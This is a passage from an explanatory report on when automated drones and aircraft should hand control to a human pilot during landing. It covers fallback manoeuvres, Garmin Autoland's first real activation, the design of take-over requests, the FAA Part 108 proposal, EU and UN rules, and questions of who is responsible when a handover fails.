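| The sensor for height above the ground stops working | Go around, hold or return, using barometric height | A choice of landing method, once the aircraft is holding |
| Satellite position is lost | Climb with level wings, or hover with drift | Steering by camera, if the link is fast enough |
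| The camera system misjudges the runway | Go around and hold; land by satellite navigation if that is accurate enough | Recognising the runway in the picture |
| The flight computer fails | Only what a second computer or a separate parachute can do | Nothing, if commands pass through the failed computer |

When a sensor stops working, the aircraft can switch to a manoeuvre that does not need it. A sensor that keeps giving wrong but plausible values is worse, because the aircraft may not detect that it needs a fallback, or may base the fallback on the same values. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the monitor a different data source from the system it checks.

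If the vision system becomes unreliable, the rest of the aircraft still works, and it can climb away without seeing the runway. The difficult part is detecting when this has happened, and the three monitors did poorly at it. If the aircraft later needs an emergency landing, the results of Guerin and colleagues suggest that the same fog may also impair its choice of landing spot.

A failed flight computer disables the automation, any monitor that runs on it and, in many designs, the remote pilot's controls. The objection is then correct about the fallback, but it does not support a handover, because the aircraft cannot carry out the pilot's commands. Only equipment separate from the failed computer helps. Hobbs and colleagues require their safety system to be completely independent of the neural network it checks. In the planned test, the aircraft also has its own limits that switch off the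 experimental controls, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

That safety pilot would take over well above the ground, within a restricted range of speeds and manoeuvres that leaves room to recover. A remote pilot who receives a damaged aircraft at 15 metres has neither that room nor the feel of the aircraft. The objection does support an immediate handover in one case, when the fault has made the aircraft's automated decisions unreliable, the controls and link still work, and an attentive pilot can see what is wrong. A drone that can no longer determine its position but that its pilot can see clearly may fit this description.

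### Systems that act when the pilot does not

Some crewed aircraft already have a fallback for an overloaded pilot. In September 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system. According to Defence Blog, it protects pilots who are distracted, overloaded or unconscious and needs no action from them, though they can override it. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who survived after passing out in a high-g manoeuvre.

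Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, which would prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory and the company developed the system with NASA, so neither is neutral, but each save is a crewed aircraft that was about to hit the ground.

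These results do not carry over directly to landing. When a fighter is about to hit the ground, pulling up is nearly always the right response. One of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command's design requirements is that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. A landing aircraft has to touch the ground, so a similar system would have to distinguish a good touchdown from a bad one within the last few metres. Losing one's bearings on a landing approach can still be fatal. An F-16 pilot died that way in the Middle East in December 2014, when the Air Force had only begun to install the system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

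Emergency autoland goes further by finishing the flight. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020, chooses an airport, flies there, radios air traffic control and lands. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported in October that the system had only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

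That emergency happened in Colorado on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland switched itself on in response to the pressure loss, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated and that the aircraft would land in 19 minutes. The aircraft landed safely and flew again the next day.

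The pilots were conscious throughout. Their company's chief executive, Chris Townsley, told the press that they had decided to leave the system on and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. He cited the cloud, the mountains, the ice, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and a system that could only be fully on or fully off, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. This is the company's account of its own crew. Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration said the aircraft had lost contact with air traffic control and that the agency was investigating.

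If the account is right, two trained pilots with full authority to take control judged that the aircraft was safer without them at the controls. If the automation had disengaged when the cabin lost pressure, they would have had two problems to handle at once. But they had many minutes to watch the automation and change their minds, which a remote pilot on final approach would not have.

A reader who commented on Ryan's article was less impressed, arguing that Autoland had crossed high mountains with a depressurised cabin when there was lower ground in another direction, and that fear or poor training may have kept the pilots from intervening. Neither point is established, but both are reasonable concerns. A fallback designed for an unconscious pilot may not be the best response to every fault, and pilots may stop considering whether they could do better.

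The radio message was also wrong, because the system had reacted to the cabin pressure but reported on the pilots' condition. This led to false early reports. An unmanned aircraft would do better to announce what it is about to do and when, because controllers need that information whatever the pilot's condition.

A single successful landing is also weak evidence of reliability, because at 95% confidence it rules out only success rates below 5%. Most of the evidence that Autoland works comes from the tests used to approve it, and a designer of an unmanned aircraft would need similar tests for each fallback.

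### Climbing first and handing over later

The aircraft can also use a fallback to gain time before handing over. If a sensor fails at 30 metres, the aircraft goes around, climbs to a safe height and circles before prompting the pilot to take control or choose what to do next.

This changes the earlier comparison of losses, in which a successful go-around ended the danger. Suppose the automation still cannot land after the go-around, so the pilot has to. The go-around succeeds 95% of the time, and a pilot with ample time does the wrong thing 3% of the time. The aircraft then survives in 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92%, of cases. An immediate handover to the overloaded pilot saved it in 83% of cases at 30 metres and 97% at 60 metres. Climbing first is therefore safer at 30 metres and less safe at 60, and the two options are equally safe at about 37 metres. That is slightly below the 41 metres found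 before, because the aircraft now has to survive both the go-around and the pilot's landing.

Waiting is a poor choice if the fault is spreading, as in the F-16, or if the battery is nearly empty. In those cases the aircraft should land or open its parachute while it can.

While the aircraft circles, the automation can prepare the pilot. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose that automation near its limits should consult a person early, as a colleague would, and carry out the answer itself. In their scripted example from air traffic control, two aircraft are on conflicting paths. The best solution is to turn one of them right, and the second best is to turn it left, which makes the flight longer. The right turn would bring the aircraft too close to a neighbouring controller's airspace, and the automation has no authority to arrange that, so it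 asks its own controller while the turn would still work.

The design adapts the timing of the question to the person's workload but keeps the kind of information the same, so the person knows what to expect. This works well for an aircraft in a holding pattern, which can repeat the question if it first came at a bad time.

The content of the request also matters. In the drone study *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, 400 online participants got a 10-second warning, then had 7 seconds to choose among six actions, such as going down or landing at once. Some participants heard only beeps and had to work out the problem from icons around the camera picture. Others also saw the important icons light up, and others heard a spoken explanation as well, such as "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude."

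| Take-over request | Correct choices, all 20 situations | Correct choices, 13 selected situations |
|---|---|---|
| Beeps only | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Highlighted icons | 51.3% | 56.9% |
| Highlighted icons and speech | 57.3% | 67.6% |

The researchers left out seven situations after seeing the results, because people in those situations noticed the problem but chose wrongly or misunderstood the landing options. The significant advantage for speech is based on the remaining 13, so the smaller difference in the first column is a fairer estimate of how much a spoken message improves decisions.

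Participants took about 3 seconds to choose, whichever request they got. Shortening the message to "Strong wind! High altitude!" saved about a second of speech but did not make people faster or more accurate. Lighting up each icon only when the voice mentioned it did not help either. Designers therefore have little reason to shorten the message if the aircraft has time to deliver the full version.

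The full 17 seconds of warning and decision would use up 27 metres of height on the landing slope, but would have almost no effect on a circling aircraft.

The mistakes show what to add to the message. When a propeller or camera was damaged and there was an obstacle ahead, many people chose to land immediately, although an icon showed that landing was impossible there. The request had drawn attention to the damage but left out that landing was impossible. Several participants wanted a hint about the solution. A prepared message for a holding aircraft could state the fault, what the aircraft is doing, how long it can continue and which actions are still possible, for example, "Height sensor failed. Holding at 120 metres, 20 minutes of fuel. You can land by satellite height or divert."

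Even with the best request, people chose wrongly in more than 40% of all situations. They were untrained and had only short instructions, so professional pilots should do better. But they also had an easier task, with no second aircraft to watch and only a button to press. The study supports spoken explanations, but it gives no reason to think that a good message makes a rushed handover safe.

Grindley and colleagues reviewed 52 publications, which propose improving handovers through changes to the interface, to training, to the automation itself and to the organisation around the pilot. The review concludes that researchers need to better understand how these measures apply to unmanned aircraft and how much they help.

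A hold before the handover makes each of these measures easier to use. It leaves time for the interface to display an explanation of the fault and for the pilot to go through a procedure practised in a simulator. If the pilot on duty is busy with another aircraft, a few minutes of circling may also give the organisation enough time to assign one of the two to a colleague.

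## What the rules demand, and who answers for a failed handover

The law limits which of these options a designer may use. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants to rule out manual flying on routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. European drone rules leave the choice largely to the company that runs the flight. A UN regulation for cars gives the most precise requirements for what the vehicle must do when its driver ignores a request to take over.

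### The US proposal for flights beyond the pilot's sight

In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, known as Part 108, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025). The rules would replace individual waivers and cover deliveries, farming, surveying and other low-altitude flights by aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), a limit somewhat above Watchkeeper's weight.

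The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight") describes two jobs. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, while flight coordinators would oversee the flights and "intervene to ensure safe conditions, if necessary". Neither job would require a pilot's certificate.

A flight coordinator is in effect a remote pilot with fewer controls. According to the draft's preamble, quoted in DroneXL (2025), the required interface "would not permit pilot-in-the-loop designs that rely on manual control". This excludes sticks, throttles, pedals and hobbyists' hand-held controllers. Buttons, knobs and touchscreens would be allowed only for "simple commands such as changes in air speed, altitude, and heading".

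The FAA reasons that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous. It adds in the preamble that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention, partly because nobody on board can keep the flight safe. These reasons describe a trend but are not evidence that automation lands drones more safely than people do.

Some aircraft might have no flight coordinator, and so nobody to receive a take-over request. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025) points out that a company would have to assign a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions require it.

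Under the draft, an aircraft in trouble on final approach could prompt its coordinator to choose a go-around or a new heading, but could not make the coordinator fly by hand. If the coordinator did not respond, the automation would still be flying. Companies would also need procedures for a lost control link.

This removes the most dangerous kind of handover, but a pilot can still make a bad choice with a button, as Watchkeeper's did in 2018. The draft also makes the fallback more important, because a drone like the Matrice that crashed in 2019 would need a way to come down safely without position data.

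### Objections to the ban on manual control

The FAA received more than 3,000 comments on the proposed rule, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary. Industry groups argued that the rule removes human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground companies that rely on skilled pilots. Aloft, which makes drone software, told the FAA that most flights beyond the pilot's sight today combine automation with human control. It said pilot intervention is an intentional safety tool, proven under thousands of waivers.

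The manufacturer DJI gives three examples in *Part 108 Can Unlock BVLOS. Let's Make Sure It Works For Everyone*: security patrols, inspections and drones that fly to emergencies ahead of the police. These operations often switch between automatic flight and manual control. The draft would exclude even DJI's own docking stations, which automate much of the work. DJI has a stake in the rule, because the draft would also exclude its drones for being made outside the United States. But researchers at the Drone Response Lab, University of Notre Dame, also write in their *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* that a pilot in emergency response often works with the automation and makes critical adjustments in real time.

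The thousands of waivers show that companies can fly safely with a pilot who is able to take over, but not how often a pilot's intervention prevented or caused an accident. A pilot who inspects a bridge with one drone is already following it closely and decides when to take the controls, while a coordinator in a delivery centre may not have looked at a particular drone since it took off. The draft treats both alike, although the case for manual control is much stronger for the bridge inspection.

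The case for an emergency handover is strongest when a drone has lost its position but the pilot can see it. That situation mostly falls outside Part 108, which is for flights beyond the pilot's sight. A pilot who relies on a camera and a slow link loses much of the advantage that the objectors have in mind.

DroneXL (2025) published a counter-proposal that would keep most of the draft but add a separate track for low-risk flights. A certificated pilot would be responsible for each of these flights and would either fly by hand or supervise a simple pre-programmed route. This would allow manual control where a pilot is most likely to be paying attention. The proposal would still need a rule against take-over requests in the last seconds of a landing, because having a certificate does not help a pilot react faster over a slow link.

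In *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025), the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, which represents 39 unions, argues that five hours of supervised experience is too little for a flight coordinator. It cites a minimum of 25 hours with a check pilot in other commercial flying, and wants coordinators to have training and certificates equivalent to those of commercial pilots. A coordinator who cannot fly by hand needs less practice in manual flying, but still has to understand the automation. The Watchkeeper crew of 2015 did not understand their aircraft's automation well enough, even though the captain had flown 39 sorties on the type.

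The ban on manual control remains a proposal. The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026, but only for comments on which aircraft must give way and how they broadcast their position (*Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, 2026). The notice did not indicate any change on manual control. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule, but Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the FAA missed it and that the rule was still under federal review the next morning.

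### What European rules ask of drone companies

Under the European Union's 2019 drone regulation, a company needs no permission for the lowest-risk flights. For riskier ones, it usually has to assess the risk and obtain an authorisation. The standard method for assessing the risk is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. The company rates the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the two ratings together give one of six levels. At higher levels, the authority expects more evidence that the company meets a list of safety objectives.

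Several of these objectives concern human error. The company needs a policy under which crew members declare themselves fit before a flight. From the second level upwards, it must show that the control station suits the crew and the job. From the third, the aircraft must protect itself against pilot inputs that would take it outside its safe range of speeds and attitudes. Procedures, training and design must also help the crew recover from mistakes.

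SORA thus treats the pilot as a possible source of error as well as a safeguard. But a declaration of fitness before take-off cannot reveal that a pilot has become overloaded during the approach. And protection against a steep dive would not stop a pilot from cutting the engine at 12 metres unless the designers had also foreseen that mistake.

The EU regulation also provides for autonomous flights, which it defines as flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. European law therefore does not require a person who can take the controls, but the company must allocate the pilot's tasks and responsibilities for every phase of an autonomous flight beforehand.

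### European rules on artificial intelligence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control in 2024. The guidance distinguishes three levels of AI. Level 1 software assists a person, level 2 software works with a person who can take over its tasks, and level 3 software decides and acts largely by itself. In the lower half of level 3, the person has limited authority, and only once the system raises an alert.

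A remote pilot who watches dozens of deliveries and acts on take-over requests best fits that last description. But the detailed guidance covers only levels 1 and 2. Its advice to designers is to make systems that tolerate human mistakes and help people detect them. One possible safeguard in the guidance is to monitor the AI's output during flight and switch to a conventional backup system if the output becomes unreliable. The guidance is not binding, and it does not specify what an aircraft should do if its pilot ignores an alert on final approach.

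Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act sets binding rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and override it. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

Stopping is usually safe for a factory machine, but an aeroplane on final approach cannot safely halt in the air. The nearest equivalent is a command to go around and hold. Watchkeeper's engine cut was literally a stop button, and at 12 metres it brought the aircraft down. A designer using Article 14 as a guide would therefore have to consider what state the aircraft would be in after the pilot pressed the button.

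Article 14 does not apply directly to most drones. The Act exempts products covered by the EU's aviation law, including unmanned aircraft and their remote-control equipment, from nearly all of its requirements. However, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI. Human oversight requirements for drones will therefore come from EASA and the Commission, which can adapt the idea of a safe stop to aircraft.

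### A car that must stop by itself

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. It deals with an unresponsive person in more detail than any of the aviation rules described here.

When the system approaches its limits, it must issue a take-over request early enough for a safe transition, and it keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the warning must become more insistent no later than 4 seconds after the request. If the driver still does not take over, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It slows down, switches on its hazard lights and stops. After a severe failure, the car may start this manoeuvre at once.

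The car must also check whether the driver is available, for example from blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve by itself instead of asking the driver to take over, and it may delay giving up control until the danger has passed. The regulation requires the driver to confirm a handover, provides a fallback if the driver doesn't respond, and bans handovers just before a collision.

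The 10-second wait is too long for a landing. The aircraft in the earlier example sinks 16 metres in that time, so if it requested a handover at 15 metres, it would be on the ground before the fallback was due. The order of events applies better to a landing, with the aircraft requesting a handover only while it can still wait for a response and otherwise acting first.

| Rules | Handover to a person | If nobody responds |
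|---|---|---|
| US Part 108 proposal | Not required; simple commands allowed, manual flying barred | The automation is still flying; companies need procedures for a lost link |
| SORA | Neither required nor barred | No specific rule for an ignored request; objectives on recovery from human error from the third level |
| EASA guidance on AI | Allowed | No specific rule; a backup system is one suggested safeguard |
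| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person must be able to intervene, but the machine need not hand over | No specific rule; applies to drones only indirectly |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (cars) | The car must request one when it reaches its limits | The car must slow down and stop |

### The pilot as a "moral crumple zone"

A company can comply with rules on human oversight by putting a person in charge who has no real chance of preventing an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system tends to get the blame for a crash, even if that person had little control over what the system did. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

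One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand at night in cruise. They stalled the aircraft and did not recover. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts focused on these and neglected how automation had left the crew unprepared for this situation. The crew had a little over four minutes before impact, while a remote pilot who receives a landing aircraft at 15 metres has only a few seconds.

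Elish's argument does not excuse every pilot. The pilot who cut Watchkeeper's engine in 2018, for example, chose to intervene. A fair test is whether a competent pilot in the same position, with the same screens and delay, would probably have done better. In the earlier worked example, an overloaded pilot who gets control at 15 metres over a satellite link fails about 90% of the time, so a crash in that case is stronger evidence against the decision to hand over than against the pilot.

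Misplaced blame can also lead to worse designs. In that example, the expected loss is 90 units from the handover and 6 from an automatic go-around. Suppose the company bears only 5 of the 100 units that a crash costs if the pilot was in control. The handover then costs the company 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 units, while the go-around still costs 6. The company would save money by choosing the handover, even though it leads to a crash 18 times as often.

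Employers usually have to pay for their employees' mistakes, so few companies could save much in damages by blaming their pilot. But a finding of pilot error may still spare the company a redesign or the loss of its permit. Regulators can weaken the incentive to blame the pilot by counting every crash soon after a take-over request as a failure of the automated system, even if the pilot had control at impact.

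### When one party acts and another answers

In *Measuring Human-Automation Function Allocation* (2014), the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett, with So Young Kim and Karen Feigh, compares who carries out each function with who is accountable for the result. They use "authority" to mean carrying out a function, which is narrower than the power to decide who has control. A mismatch occurs when the machine carries out a function and a person is accountable for it.

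Such a mismatch creates work, because someone who must answer for the result has good reason to check it. During an automatic landing, the machine may control the throttle, descent, steering and flare. A pilot who is accountable for all four has four things to monitor during the busiest part of the flight. Holding the pilot accountable is meant to make the landing safer, but it can add to the workload that makes a handover dangerous.

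A pilot who oversees 50 drones cannot do all this checking for every landing, however easy the job feels in quiet conditions. The company can assign each pilot fewer drones, or accept that the pilot is accountable only for certain decisions, such as whether to pause deliveries in bad weather. If it does neither, the pilot remains formally accountable for landings that nobody is really supervising.

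A late handover gives the pilot control of the aircraft without the time or information needed to fly it. The pilot's authority then appears to match their responsibility, because they now fly the aircraft as well as answer for it, but this is fair only if they are also able to act.

### If nobody is flying, who answers?

Removing the pilot does not settle who is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines which learn may behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users can predict or control. It may then be unfair to blame any of them, which leaves the victims of an accident with nobody to hold to account. If a pilot has final authority, victims at least have someone to hold to account, and the pilot has a strong reason to care about each flight.

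The gap in responsibility is narrower for a delivery drone than for a machine that keeps learning in use. Someone approved the software, set the wind limits and chose the fallback, and these choices can all be examined after a crash. But different organisations made them. After a failed landing, the manufacturer may blame the delivery company's maintenance, the delivery company may blame the software, and both may blame a supplier of navigation or traffic data.

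The FAA's answer is to "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations", according to the preamble, as quoted by DroneXL. This has advantages because a company can pay compensation, change its procedures or ground a fleet, whereas an individual pilot can do little to prevent the next accident.

But the draft also makes the operations supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's aircraft. US regulations use almost the same words for the captain of a single aircraft. A captain is on board, but this supervisor may be asleep when one of several hundred drones fails to land. If the law treated the supervisor like a captain, the supervisor would become the moral crumple zone instead of someone lower in the company.

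NBAA is also concerned that the draft sets few qualifications for managers, which could leave companies without aviation expertise or "a clear structure of accountability". It wants a minimum standard of relevant experience. This would help if those managers also had the power to change the height limit for handovers or the number of drones per pilot, because these largely determine whether a pilot can respond.

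According to the FAA fact sheet, companies would keep records that include the names of the staff assigned to each flight, and would report events such as unplanned landings and losses of control. The fact sheet does not mention recording when an alarm sounded, what the screen showed or how many other aircraft needed attention. From the listed records alone, an investigator could tell who was on duty but not whether that person had a chance to take over safely.

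Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, prosecutors cannot charge the person in the driving seat for the way an approved car drives itself, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator. After a take-over request, this protection lasts until a set transition period ends. A similar rule for drones could keep the company answerable until the pilot has confirmed the handover and has had enough time to regain control. If the request came at 15 metres, the flight would usually end before then, so the company would answer for any crash.
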